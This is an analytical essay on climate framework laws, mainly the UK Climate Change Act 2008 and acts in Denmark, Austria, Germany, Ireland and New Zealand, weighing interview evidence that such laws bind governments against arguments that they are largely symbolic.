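# Do framework statutes constrain fast-moving technologies? The record of climate framework laws and what it suggests for AI legislation

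## What a framework statute is and how climate framework laws work

A framework statute is a law that sets goals, duties and institutions and leaves the specific measures to later decisions. Legislatures tend to use one when a problem will run for decades, cuts across many ministries, or changes faster than they can pass new laws. The UK enacted a climate framework law, the *Climate Change Act 2008*, and by October 2025, according to Averchenkova and Chan of the London School of Economics, 69 countries had 75 such laws. Lawmakers in the EU, South Korea, Japan and Canada have more recently drafted statutes on artificial intelligence that also leave much of their content for later. Scholars and politicians disagree about whether framework laws constrain anyone, partly because they use terms loosely.

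### Framework, skeleton and instrument laws

Climate researchers define climate change acts fairly narrowly. *Taking stock of Climate Change Acts in Europe* (Nash and Steurer, 2019) counts a law as one only if it is a framework law adopted by a parliament, lays down general principles and obligations for climate policymaking, and explicitly aims to cut greenhouse gas emissions through "specific measures to be implemented at a later stage". This excludes government climate strategies, which come from the executive alone, and laws about a single sector or policy tool.

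A law built around one tool, such as a carbon price or a vehicle mandate, is usually an instrument law, meaning that it acts directly on firms or people. The EU's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, requires polluting industries to stay within their emission allowances or buy spare ones from others, so it directly affects a power company's costs. A framework law on its own does not impose such costs.

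Framework statutes reach firms through delegated rules, which are the regulations, standards or guidelines that ministers or agencies later make under powers the statute grants. Every modern state uses delegated rules, but people disagree about how much of a law's content should be left to them. Critics call a statute skeleton legislation when it leaves nearly all its real content to delegated rules. The Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, treats "framework" and "skeleton" as synonyms for "bills that contain powers rather than policy".

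The words "framework" and "skeleton" both carry a judgement. In the Scottish Parliament's *Inquiry into Framework Legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025), the legal scholar Andrew Tickell called "skeleton" a term of abuse and said "framework" sounds nice and friendly. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Note of Committee fact-finding visit to London*, members of the House of Lords committee that scrutinises delegated powers told visiting Scottish colleagues that such bills did not merit a word as positive as "framework". Several witnesses to the inquiry preferred to think of a spectrum, from bills that only state aims to bills full of decisions, and the inquiry ended without a precise definition. Below, "framework" covers the whole spectrum and "skeleton" covers only bills that do little more than state aims.

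Fast-moving technology is one of the better justifications for a statute that leaves most of the detail to later regulations. The same Lords members could see a case for skeleton provisions there, and gave online safety as an example. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) takes a harder line. It states that delegated legislation should only fill in details and make necessary amendments, and that it is constitutionally objectionable for a government to seek powers simply because it has not yet decided its policy. In practice, a government that cannot yet know the right rule will bring forward much the same bill as one that has put off choosing, so the two are hard to tell apart.

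### The UK Act, step by step

The UK turned to legislation after a voluntary approach had failed. Labour promised in its 1997 manifesto to cut emissions by 20%, but by 2003 the plan was clearly off track. *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024), a case study commissioned for a report on lessons for AI regulation, cites the Institute for Government's explanation that the environment department could not get the ministries covering transport, industry and buildings to act. Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted a bill in 2005, the main parties came to support the idea, and only five MPs voted against the final version, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025).

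Section 1 of the Act requires the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, to ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least a given percentage below their 1990 level. Parliament originally set the figure at 80%, and in June 2019 the government raised it to 100%, or net zero, by order. British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets a minister amend an Act without a new Act. Except in some technical cases, the minister can use the power only if there have been significant developments in climate science or in European or international law. The minister must also take independent advice and get Parliament's approval. The section doesn't require the new percentage to be higher than the old one, whereas Mexico's law allows changes to its emissions targets only if they increase ambition (World Bank, 2020).

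A target 42 years away puts little pressure on anyone in office, so section 4 divides the time into carbon budgets, each a legal cap on total net emissions over five years. The government must set each budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before the period begins. According to the official explanatory notes, this gives at least eleven and a half years' warning and is intended to provide certainty. The fourth budget, which covers 2023 to 2027, had to be set by 30 June 2011, but ministers do not have to present the final figures to Parliament until 31 May 2029, almost eighteen years later. The Conservatives, in opposition when the bill went through, wanted yearly targets because they feared that five-year ones would let one government push the blame for failure on to the next. Diski and Collington think events have arguably proved them right.

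Once the deadline for setting a carbon budget has passed, ministers cannot revoke the budget. They can amend it only if the basis for the original decision has changed significantly, and they cannot amend it after the budget period ends. But a government may borrow up to 1% of the following budget and carry forward any surplus. It may also count carbon credits, up to a limit that it sets by order. The law therefore caps an account of emissions net of credits, and the UK's physical emissions can run somewhat above the cap.

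Section 13, which still stood in this form in August 2026, then requires the Secretary of State to prepare proposals and policies that he or she "considers will enable" the budgets to be met. The word "considers" leaves the first judgement of whether they are adequate with the minister. Section 14 requires the minister to lay them before Parliament, with timescales and effects on each sector, as soon as is reasonably practicable after setting a budget, but it sets no calendar date. The Act does not prescribe the means, so a government could rely on nuclear power, heat pumps, higher fuel taxes or some mixture, and change its approach later.

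The Act also created the Climate Change Committee (CCC), an independent body that advises the government and monitors its progress. The CCC recommends the level of each budget at least six months before the deadline for setting it, and a government that chooses a different level must publish its reasons. Each year, normally by 30 June, the CCC reports to Parliament on progress and on whether the country is likely to meet its budgets. Ministers must reply by 15 October. They may direct how the committee carries out its functions, but not the content of its advice or reports. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, had wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets itself. The Labour government refused, and the CCC's role is advisory, according to Carbon Brief.

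The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 is detailed on the government's obligations, with numbers, dates and named duties in the text, but on emissions trading it is close to a skeleton for firms. Firms come in through Part 3, under which ministers "may" make regulations for emissions trading schemes. Until they do, Part 3 places no duty on any company. Early on, the Solicitors Journal described the whole Act as essentially a framework whose detail would come from later statutory instruments, the usual form of delegated rules in the UK, and examined one then being prepared, the CRC Energy Efficiency Scheme.

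If the government misses a budget, it must explain to Parliament why, and then publish proposals to compensate for the excess in later periods. The process ends there, with no fine on the government and no automatic tightening of policy. Regulations for trading schemes under Part 3 of the Act can include enforcement, but against the firms they cover. Nash and Steurer found no sanctions for missed targets in any of the seven European acts they compared, including the British one.

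### What other countries copied

Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with climate framework laws in 2025, up from four in 2008, and names New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria among those that explicitly followed the British model. These and other countries copied only parts of it. Reporting to parliament was the most widely copied part. All seven European acts that Nash and Steurer studied in 2018 required a yearly government report. All of the seven countries except Norway also had an advisory body, but only those in the UK, Ireland and Sweden had the job of reviewing the government's progress.

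Fewer countries adopted the more demanding parts of the UK act. The World Bank lists only France and New Zealand alongside the UK as having legislated carbon budgets set well in advance. As of 2018, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden had their numerical targets in separate policy documents rather than in the act itself. Averchenkova and Chan count a little over 30 framework laws with legally binding emissions targets, out of the 75. A count of countries with "a climate law" therefore includes both statutes that resemble the UK's and others that mainly create a committee and require a report.

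### Two types of duty and three things to constrain

Section 4 of the UK Act contains a clear example of each main type of duty. The government must set a carbon budget by a fixed date. This is a process duty, a duty to do something by a deadline, and anyone can check on 1 July, the day after the deadline, whether ministers have done it. The government must also ensure that the country stays within the budget. This is an outcome duty, a duty to reach a result, and nobody can say for certain whether ministers have met it until the period is over and the figures are available. For the 2050 target, the deciding statement is due by 31 May 2052. The duty to prepare adequate policies falls between the two types, since it requires a document that is good enough, at least in the minister's opinion.

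*Accountability mechanisms in climate change framework laws* (Higham, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes compliance, whether an actor did what the law required, from effectiveness, whether the law achieved its purpose. For example, Mexico's government complied with a legal requirement to create a coordinating body of ministries, but civil society groups complained that the body was not doing its job.

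A statute can constrain three different things. It can constrain the government, by making ministers set budgets, publish plans or answer an adviser. It can constrain firms, usually through delegated rules or a separate instrument law. And it can constrain the outcome, here the tonnes of greenhouse gas a country emits. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. UK emissions fell without a framework law. Before 2008 the UK had promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to cut emissions by 12.5%, and Diski and Collington point out that this target was well within reach because newly privatised electricity companies had already been switching from coal to gas. A government can also publish every report on time while emissions stay where they were. Showing that a law disciplined ministers is therefore not enough to show what it did to companies or emissions.

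### Five questions to put to any framework statute

Higham and colleagues reviewed 43 climate framework laws with four questions about accountability. The same questions work for a statute on any subject, and a fifth needs adding for technologies that change quickly:

1. What does the law oblige anyone to do?
2. Who is responsible, and to whom do they answer?
3. How does anyone determine whether they have complied?
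4. What happens if they have not?
5. What applies if the delegated rules are late?

The laws in the review were weakest on enforcement. Only around half the countries specified a penalty or a corrective step, and only five of the laws specifically provided for courts to oversee the executive. About a quarter provided for fines, penalties or orders by regulators, but these mostly concerned the supply of information and often applied to private parties. Many of the laws rely on embarrassment to make governments comply. A country's general law may fill some of these gaps, as ordinary judicial review does where courts routinely check whether public bodies have acted lawfully.

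The fifth question matters because a framework statute can fail without anyone repealing or openly breaking it. Papua New Guinea passed a climate law in 2015, but Higham and colleagues report that it remained poorly implemented because the responsible agencies failed to make the necessary regulations, and that this also caused problems for the 2016 follow-up act.

The UK Act shows how a drafter can plan for delay. In 2008 Parliament left open whether emissions from international flights and shipping should count towards the budgets. Section 30 excluded them by default and gave ministers until the end of 2012 to make regulations on the point or explain to Parliament why they had not. As of 2024, the government had announced that it would count them from the sixth budget, which begins in 2033, two decades after that deadline. The delay did less harm than it might have because section 10 requires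 ministers and the CCC to take estimates of these emissions into account when they consider each budget, and the first five budgets left room for them.

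## The case that framework laws bind governments

The fullest argument that climate framework laws constrain governments comes from researchers at the London School of Economics, including Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser, Jared Finnegan and Catherine Higham. It relies mostly on two sets of interviews. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) draws on interviews with 33 people who had worked on or around British climate policy. *Impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024) draws on 73 interviews in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. The group accepts that a law does not automatically cut emissions, but argues that once a statute has fixed the goals and dates, ministers find it harder to drop the subject or hide that they are behind.

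### Why a promise about 2050 comes cheap

A government that promises deep cuts by 2050 gets credit immediately. Most of the costs, such as more expensive fuel or new heating systems, come only when someone carries out the promise, and a government can leave much of that to its successors, who then face the same temptation. Ministers may sincerely want the country to reach the target and still prefer to start the painful part a few years later. A firm deciding whether to build a heat-pump factory with a fifteen-year payback will discount a promise that it expects ministers to soften, and if it doesn't build the factory, the cuts become harder to make.

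Economists call this a commitment problem. Fankhauser and colleagues compare it to controlling inflation, citing work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977 and by Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once firms and workers have agreed wages on that basis, it can create some extra jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than it promised. People learn to expect this and set wages higher in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Many countries responded by giving control of interest rates to a central bank run by unelected officials.

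The drafters of the UK's Climate Change Act borrowed the model of an expert body but gave theirs, the Climate Change Committee (CCC), only the power to advise. *Supplemental evidence on the impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024), the technical annex to their study, reports that some New Zealand interviewees wanted to go further and let the country's Climate Change Commission control the supply of permits in its emissions trading scheme, much as a reserve bank controls monetary policy. Others objected that this would make the commission political and could weaken public support for climate policy. As long as ministers make the decisions, a framework law can only make delay more awkward for them.

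### Four mechanisms

Averchenkova and colleagues list nine ways climate framework laws have effects, from carbon budgets to campaigning. Most of them depend on a fixed calendar of decisions, an independent body that reports publicly on progress, clear responsibilities across ministries, or the expectations of investors and litigants.

Statutory deadlines limit a minister's freedom to choose when to address climate policy. Owen Paterson, whom Fankhauser and colleagues describe as a climate sceptic, became the UK's environment secretary in 2012, when his department was due to write the first National Adaptation Programme, a plan for coping with a changing climate. One of his civil servants recalled that his reticence created "a lot more work". But the Act required the programme, so the department found the resources and published it in July 2013. Officials could move more slowly where the Act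 set no date, as with the plans for meeting carbon budgets. The government published one about two months after Parliament passed the first three budgets in 2009, but took 15 months after the fifth in 2016. The Brexit referendum had just disrupted British politics, so the lack of a deadline probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Still, the contrast with the adaptation programme is better evidence that deadlines matter than general praise from interviewees.

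Setting budgets twelve years ahead also makes them easier to pass. An experienced politician told the researchers that MPs worry less about the short-term effect on their constituents when they have to think that far ahead. The researchers count this as a strength because it shields the decision from short-term politics. But it also brings back part of the commitment problem, since MPs can vote for a tight budget knowing that somebody else will have to meet it.

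Independent assessment matters because a government that assesses its own progress can choose a flattering measure. Opposition politicians in the UK, who lack the government's analysts, rely heavily on the Climate Change Committee's figures, and business representatives use them when talking to ministers and their own senior managers. Such assessment seems to be a stronger constraint when someone has to respond to it. New Zealand's climate minister must respond to the Climate Change Commission's yearly progress report. Germany's Council of Experts on Climate Change checks emissions data and the assumptions behind ministries' plans, but the government had no duty to reply, and one interviewee said politicians tended to dismiss advice they didn't like. In New Zealand, ten interviewees wanted the commission's advice to be more independent. Some of them thought the commission had begun to judge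 what was politically feasible, which they saw as a job for elected politicians.

Clear responsibility addresses a problem Britain had before 2008, when its environment department could not get other ministries to act. At the time of the interviews, the German law made each ministry responsible for its own sector's yearly emissions budget, and a ministry that exceeded its budget had to present an immediate action programme. A German campaigner said this let people "point fingers at the ministries that are not complying". Interviewees thought the buildings ministry had made progress in complying but the transport ministry had made little effort. New Zealand's law was vaguer about who was responsible for each sector, but officials printed photographs of the responsible ministers and chief executives in the first national emissions plan.

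Small differences in wording seem to have mattered. Since 2021 Irish public bodies have had to make decisions "consistent with" the national climate plan, and every local authority has had to write its own. A local government interviewee said that nobody in any Irish local authority worked on climate action before 2021, and that every authority then created posts. New Zealand's public bodies may take the targets into account "if they think fit", and interviewees there described a much weaker effect. Officials also said that a legal duty helps in budget rounds. One New Zealander explained that a department head with limited money starts by asking what the law requires the department to do.

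Expectations bind a government when other people have acted on the assumption that the law will last. A German researcher said firms were basing investment decisions on the country's climate law and would have good reason to be angry if politicians changed it. In New Zealand, interviewees credited the law's "policy certainty" for the agreement by Fonterra, the country's largest dairy exporter, to halve its manufacturing emissions by 2030, although the government also put money into the deal. Most of those interviewed about the UK, however, thought the Act gave certainty about targets but much less about policies, which determine whether a wind farm is profitable. One person from the energy sector said commercial decisions were "more shaped by actual government action than a very long-term legal framework".

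Campaigners can also use the law in court. A former campaigner told Fankhauser and colleagues that British groups used to threaten judicial review "the whole time", which alarmed civil servants. The campaigner recalled three or four possible challenges being drafted in ten years, but said groups had realised that winning would be hard. New Zealand's law allows a court to declare that the government has missed a budget but not to order any remedy. Campaigners in Ireland and Germany have won major cases.

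### What the British interviewees said

Fankhauser and colleagues held semi-structured, anonymous interviews with 33 people: politicians, officials, CCC members and staff, company representatives, campaigners, academics and a journalist. Many had held several posts, so the interviews covered 51 perspectives. Respondents largely agreed that the Act had made political debate among specialists more regular and better informed, but the researchers concluded that it had done little to improve media debate. Respondents tended to think the Act had played a significant role in support for renewable energy, nuclear power and electricity market reform. Most thought it had made no material difference to the debate on flooding, and some said that the housing and planning ministry had barely noticed it.

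They differed on whether the Act prevented backsliding. Those who thought it did pointed out that nearly every MP had voted for it, which makes a reversal embarrassing, and that civil servants can tell a reluctant new minister that the targets are the law. The hardest test had come in 2011, when the Treasury led opposition across government to the fourth carbon budget. Ministers adopted the level the CCC had recommended but agreed to review it later, and they confirmed the budget in 2014.

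Others were looking at policies, including a former political adviser who said that ministers might back the Act but had scrapped "almost all the policies designed to implement it". Progress outside the power sector seemed to have stalled. Fankhauser and colleagues concluded that the Act was strong enough to get budgets into law, but that nobody had yet tested whether it could force a reluctant government to deliver. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), a journal article on the UK interviews, again reported that respondents disagreed about policy certainty and backsliding.

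Both camps could be right, since a law may protect a target while ministers scrap the policies for reaching it. But keeping the target is the easier part of the commitment problem, because a target imposes little burden until somebody acts on it.

### What interviewees in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand said

The 2024 study drew on video interviews with 33 people about New Zealand, 21 about Ireland and 19 about Germany. All three countries had strengthened their laws between 2019 and 2021, so interviewees could compare versions. The researchers sorted the answers into five areas of impact and counted how many people mentioned at least one positive or negative effect in each.

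| Area of impact | Mentioned a positive effect | Mentioned a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Climate governance | 67% | 7% |
| Political debate | 58% | 8% |
| Climate policies | 52% | 3% |
| Citizens and civil society | 40% | 10% |
| Society and the climate itself | no figure given | no figure given |

The share of positive responses is lower among people further from the ministries. Averchenkova and colleagues warn that the percentages are easy to misread. Minor and major effects count equally, and the same person could be counted on both sides. People who didn't mention an effect were also not necessarily denying it.

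Of the 73 people the researchers interviewed in the three countries, 34 expressed a clear view on whether the law protected against backsliding, and 25 of those thought it gave some protection. They included 11 of 12 in New Zealand and 10 of 13 in Germany, but only 4 of 9 in Ireland, where the rest were mostly waiting to see what the next election would bring. The protection they described was for long-term goals. Many people in all three countries said that a law could hardly stop a government from dropping particular policies. Several Germans thought this was already happening, because their government had proposed in June 2023 to end the automatic action programmes for ministries that overshot.

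The researchers could show little about the laws' effect on emissions. All three countries were on course to miss their current targets. The early versions of the Irish and New Zealand laws had not changed the emissions trend, and there was too little data since the amendments to judge the newer versions. Emissions per unit of economic output had been falling in all three countries, but few interviewees would credit the laws alone with changes in the real economy. The study reports an "overall expectation" that the stronger versions will cut emissions in the long run, which is a forecast by people who know the laws well.

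### How much the interviews can prove

Both studies relied on people who had taken part in climate policy. Everyone in the 2024 sample had been active in their country's climate debate, and several had campaigned for the laws. The researchers grouped members of the new advisory bodies with academics, so some of the praise for those bodies may come from their own members. They could not secure any private-sector interviews in Germany. In the UK study, CCC members and staff supplied five of the 51 perspectives, and Fankhauser had sat on the committee, as he and his co-authors disclose. The European Climate Foundation, a philanthropy that promotes climate policy, funded both studies.

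The testimony still has some value. The British sample included two climate sceptics and several people who thought the UK might be moving too fast, and supporters of the laws volunteered many complaints. Insiders are also the best available witnesses to some effects, such as a legal duty deciding an argument over staffing, which only people in the room could report.

The interviews for the 2018 study are less reliable on how long a political consensus will last. In 2013 Matthew Lockwood judged the Act's political future uncertain. Most of the 2018 interviewees were firm that there was no majority for repeal in Parliament or in any main party, and Fankhauser and colleagues noted that this seemed to contradict Lockwood and others. The interviewees may well have been right about 2018. In the University of Sussex's *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (2025), Lockwood wrote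 that his conclusion had looked too pessimistic for many years, but he was writing on the day the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

A more serious weakness is that neither study includes a country without a framework law, so we cannot tell from them what governments would have done anyway. Interviewees in Ireland and Germany found it hard to separate the effects of the national law from those of EU climate rules. Many interviewees traced Ireland's progress on renewable electricity to targets from 2015 that came before the climate law. Ireland's climate minister also led the Green Party, which might have pushed for much the same measures without the statute. This makes it harder to compare the effects of the Irish and New Zealand wording.

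The same doubt applies to the strongest claim in the UK study, one respondent's view that the power sector's transformation was "100 per cent" due to the Act and the thinking around it. Others gave some of the credit to the EU's renewable energy targets. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) report that emissions from electricity generation fell by 71% between 1990 and 2019, and attribute the fall to the phase-out of coal and heavy investment in renewables. Those physical causes don't establish how far ministers would have gone without the Act. Statistical studies that compare many countries are better suited to answering that question.

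The researchers say that the mix of people they interviewed in each country limits their analysis, and they suggest checking claims about political debate against media coverage and parliamentary records. They also concede that laws cannot guarantee results without political commitment and money. Interviewees who complained that a law had fallen short blamed a change in the political environment more often than the law's drafting.

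Averchenkova and colleagues respond on emissions by judging climate framework laws against their "primary purpose", which they describe as reforming how a country governs climate policy. That means getting ministries to coordinate, plan beyond the next election and account for what they have done. By that test the evidence is reasonably good. Interviewees in several countries independently described similar changes, and an outsider could check some of these, such as new posts in Irish local authorities or a plan published under a reluctant minister.

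But the commitment problem was that governments put off emission cuts, and better procedure solves it only if the cuts follow. The group's own annex describes the effects on governance and debate as significant mainly to the extent that they lead to lasting changes in society and the climate. A few interviewees thought the laws might have made action less likely. A German campaigner said the 2021 amendments had produced "a kind of satisfaction" among the public, as if enough had been done, and two people in New Zealand, one from civil society and one from business, criticised their law for enabling greenwashing.

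## The case that framework laws are mostly symbolic

Sceptics start from the same commitment problem as the LSE researchers. They think a law with a 2050 goal and no penalty makes it even easier for a government to make a promise without acting on it, because the government can point to a parliamentary vote. On this view, most climate framework laws are symbolic legislation: they signal concern, but their makers neither designed them to change conduct nor expected them to.

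### Why a parliament would pass a law that does little

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) that, when business is regulated, large, unorganised groups often settle for reassurance and go quiet, while small, organised ones get the material benefits. In environmental law, for example, millions of voters want cleaner air, but few have time to check what a statute requires. The handful of companies that would have to pay for it read every clause. A politician can satisfy the voters with an ambitious title and the companies with an exemption. The voters then stop pressing, and the companies carry on much as before.

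Jens Newig, a German scholar of environmental policy, tested the idea on two German measures, including the Summer Smog Act of 1995. The act dealt with ozone, which forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases and solvents. In a 1993 poll, 72% of Germans supported banning traffic in big cities when ozone passed set levels. The car industry opposed even temporary speed limits because it feared they would set a precedent for a general limit on motorways. The act achieved little, but press coverage of summer smog dropped abruptly after it passed. Environmental issues normally fade more slowly, so Newig thought the act itself had calmed people down.

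Newig's example of a law that was not symbolic was a 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants. An ordinance ranks below a statute in German law, so in this case the practical effect came from a delegated rule, while the statute itself was symbolic. A framework law with little substance of its own may therefore still matter if rules like that one follow it.

Newig also distinguished symbolic laws from laws that simply fail. Germany's 1994 waste act changed almost as little as the smog act, but its supporters believed it would work. He thought citizens might be partly willing to be deceived, which seems plausible for climate policy, since many voters who want lower emissions also drive and heat their homes with gas.

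Nobody can read a legislature's mind, so a sceptic has to go by the text and what happens afterwards. Five signs suggest a symbolic law:

- The main goal falls due long after the present government will have left office, with no nearer target on the way.
- Nobody in particular answers for missing the goal, and nothing happens if they do.
- The costly measures wait for a later plan or agreement, with no default if it never comes.
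- The numbers sit outside the statute, or an escape clause lets ministers loosen them.
- Public attention falls once the law has passed, and conduct stays the same.

One sign proves little, since even the UK Act has no sanction for a missed budget.

### Seven European acts

Nash and Steurer asked in 2019 whether Europe's climate change acts were living policy processes or symbolic gestures. They compared the legal texts of seven acts and checked official documents to see whether governments had carried out the steps set out in the five oldest.

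Most of the seven acts showed the first sign. Those in Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden had no binding target before 2045 or 2050, while Austria's set limits only up to 2020. Only the UK's combined near and distant targets with a duty to plan for them. Finland's act set a cut of at least 80% by 2050 but allowed a different figure, possibly a lower one, if EU law or a treaty set one. Norway's required each new target to go further than the last.

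Governments mostly followed the required procedures, but their plans had gaps or lacked detail. British ministers completed all 43 procedural steps due between 2008 and 2017, but by their own figures their latest plan left a 6% gap to the fourth carbon budget. Ireland published its first plan as required, while its emissions were rising. The country's advisory council found that the plan lacked the detail the act called for, and Friends of the Earth called it "more an 'action promise' than an action plan". Finland's plan listed measures that could close its gap for 2030 but left the details to future plans.

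Nash and Steurer judged that the acts were probably inadequate to decarbonise their countries by 2050, and they proposed sanctions for sectors that miss their targets. They still concluded that the acts were living processes "to varying extents". They were comparing the acts with the national climate strategies that governments had published since the early 2000s, which were little more than bookkeeping. A new government can let a strategy lapse, but it needs a vote in parliament to repeal an act.

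The acts look weak compared with the 2050 goal and fairly strong compared with the strategies they replaced. Nash and Steurer worked from documents, so they could show that ministers had published a plan but not whether writing it had changed any decision. The LSE interviews are better evidence on that question.

### Denmark: a weak act and its replacement

Denmark's 2014 climate act committed the country to becoming a "low-emissions society" by 2050 but set no numerical target. Lawyers generally thought it did little beyond creating a Climate Council, requiring the government to present its strategies, and giving the public some chances to take part. The main target, a 40% cut in emissions by 2020, was in a 2013 government plan rather than the act. When a new government took office in 2015, its climate minister argued that 37% would be more acceptable. The government could abandon the 40%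 target without asking parliament to change the law.

*From symbolism to substance* (Nash and Steurer, 2022) describes the 2014 act as largely symbolic and the 2020 act that replaced it as substantive. The main changes appear below, with details of the new act taken from *The Climate Act* (2020), an entry in the Climate Change Laws of the World database, and *Climate Change Act*, a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

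| | 2014 act | 2020 act |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 2050 | A "low-emissions society", with no figure | Climate neutrality |
| Nearer target | None in the act | 70% below 1990 levels by 2030 |
| Later targets | Every five years, ten years ahead, under a political agreement outside the act | Every five years, ten years ahead, in the act |
| Climate Council | Yearly recommendations to the minister | Doubled funds, elects its own chair and members, also evaluates policy |
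| Reporting | Yearly report to parliament | Yearly report and programme, examination by parliament, corrective measures if targets slip |

Parliament added a target for 2025 of 50–54% the following year, according to Climate Policy Radar's *The Climate Act* (2020).

The politics had changed as much as the text. In both cases a new government proposed the act after an election, but in 2014 few people paid attention, and momentum faded before parliament finished with the bill. By 2019 there had been school strikes and a citizens' initiative for a climate law. Dyrhauge reports in *The new Danish climate law* that climate displaced immigration as the main topic of that year's elections. The parties competed over climate policy, and on 6 December 2019 the new Social Democratic government reached a deal with other parties on the law.

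This history is awkward for Edelman's theory as well as for defenders of the 2014 act. In the theory, governments pass symbolic laws to placate voters who are demanding action. But Denmark passed its weak law when voters were demanding little, and its strong one when they were demanding more. Nash and Steurer (2021), in *Climate Change Acts in Scotland, Austria, Denmark and Sweden*, found a similar pattern across six acts. Strong public attention and thorough debate in parliament lay behind all the more ambitious ones. These mattered more than whether the government was on the left or right, and centre-left governments set weak targets when few people were paying attention. Six acts is a small sample, and the 43 interviews ended in May 2019, before the Danish election, so they could not cover how the 2020 act came about. But the pattern suggests that many weak climate laws come from indifference,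 and a law that few voters noticed is unlikely to have placated them.

Denmark is also the best evidence that a weak law can be a step towards a strong one. The Climate Council and the yearly reports outlasted the change of government in 2015, while the 40% target did not. In 2017 the council warned that the green transition would "come to a halt" after existing measures expired. In 2020 parliament could strengthen the council and move an existing schedule for setting targets into the statute. But *From symbolism to substance* gives much of the credit to the politics of 2019 and 2020, which might have produced a strong act even if Denmark had never had a weak one. The old law probably made the new one easier to write, but there is little sign that it created the demand for a stronger law.

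### Austria: what happened when the numbers ran out

Unlike Denmark's act, Austria's 2011 act included figures for the near future. EU and international law already limited Austrian emissions outside the EU's trading system, and the act allowed the government to divide those limits among sectors. JUSLINE's *Anl. 2 KSG*, the text of one annex, gives a figure for each sector and year. Emissions from buildings, for example, had to fall from 10.0 million tonnes in 2013 to 7.9 million in 2020. Nash and Steurer thought other countries should try sectoral targets.

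Section 7 of Austria's climate act (JUSLINE, *§ 7 KSG Klimaschutz-Verantwortlichkeitsmechanismus*) left the consequences of exceeding the limits to a separate agreement. Years later the Rechnungshof, Austria's court of audit, found that there was still no rule making the federal government and the states share the cost of buying emission allowances according to who had caused the excess. The act also created two advisory bodies. Parliament abolished one in 2017, and the Rechnungshof criticised the other for having no clear remit (*Presseinformation zum Bericht „Klimaschutz in Österreich“*, 2021).

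Austria's emissions fell until 2014 and then tended to rise. A progress report published by the Austrian Parliament attributed the rise to cheap fossil fuels, a strong economy and a lack of new, effective measures. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the national environment agency, Austria emitted 50.2 million tonnes in 2019 against a limit of 48.3 million, but it could carry over unused room from 2013 to 2016. The pandemic brought emissions below the limit in 2020.

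The table in the annex then ended, and the act contained no default for a period without agreed numbers. Nobody repealed the act, but Madner (2026), in *Report on Austria*, writes that the country has "de facto been without a functioning Climate Protection Act" since 2020. The conservative People's Party and the Greens failed for years to agree on a successor, according to a newspaper report translated by the CCCA, an Austrian network for climate research. In the UK, by contrast, ministers set each budget more than a decade ahead, so a few years of deadlock would have left several budgets in force.

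A new bill may end the gap. Austria's government adopted it on 2 December 2026, and *Regierung beschließt Klimagesetz* (News.at, 2026) reports that parliament should vote in January. The bill aims for climate neutrality by 2040, ten years before the EU. The sectoral targets and measures will come in a separate roadmap, which the government plans to produce by the end of 2027. *Klimaschutzgesetz ohne Verbindlichkeiten, aber mit Klausel* (Schilly, 2026) describes a clause under which the government would adjust the roadmap if the economy suffered serious upheaval. If Austria looks likely to miss its EU targets, a scientific council will make recommendations that the government can adopt.

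Norbert Totschnig, the environment minister, spoke of the "declaratory character" of the bill's targets, while Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler promised a binding legal framework in a press release, APA-OTS's *Vizekanzler Babler* (2026). The Greens, now in opposition, called the bill a law without consequences in APA-OTS's *Maurer* (2026). Telling business that the targets are declaratory while telling voters that they are binding is close to what Edelman's theory would predict.

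There are two reasons not to call the bill symbolic yet. First, Newig excluded openly declaratory laws from his definition, because a law presented as having no legal force deceives nobody. Second, Austria's chamber of commerce rejects the 2040 goal and warns of higher costs and a loss of competitiveness, which it would have little reason to do if it thought the bill would have no effect. Perhaps it expects the roadmap to contain real obligations. The roadmap will be a better test, but the old act's history shows that such a document can take a long time.

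### Lockwood: the law depends on the politics

Even the UK Act, which has the most detailed text of the seven, is open to Matthew Lockwood's criticism in his 2013 article *The political sustainability of climate policy* that locking in a commitment by law "does not guarantee political lock-in". Legal lock-in means that ministers must comply or change the statute, whereas political lock-in means that enough people have a stake in the policy for no government to want to change it.

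Supporters of the UK's Climate Change Act had assumed that voters who cared about the climate would hold ministers to account through Parliament. Lockwood (2013) argued in the working paper *The Political Sustainability of the 2008 Climate Change Act* that the bill had passed during a burst of public attention in the mid-2000s, and that voters did not rank climate highly enough, especially against energy costs, to do this. He drew on Eric Patashnik's argument that reforms tend to last if they displace old institutions and if people build businesses and investments around them. Lockwood found some of this in the UK, particularly among businesses, but not enough to protect the Act from party conflict.

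His later article, *A hard Act to follow?*, questions whether the Act produced the cross-party consensus its admirers credit it with. The UK had already lost most of its coal mining in the 1980s, its economy ran largely on services, and its high-carbon industries were weaker than those of Australia or the United States. On this account, the Act looked robust because the consensus left few politicians wanting to attack it. Ministers also kept control of the policies that imposed costs, and later reversed course on onshore wind, low-carbon homes and carbon capture.

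Much of the pressure also came from the EU, whose 2020 renewable energy target many in the British government had resisted. The EU set two of the more important transport policies, emission standards for new vehicles and support for biofuels, while the Act had little effect on transport. The CCC itself credited policies agreed at EU level with around 40% of the fall in UK emissions since 1990.

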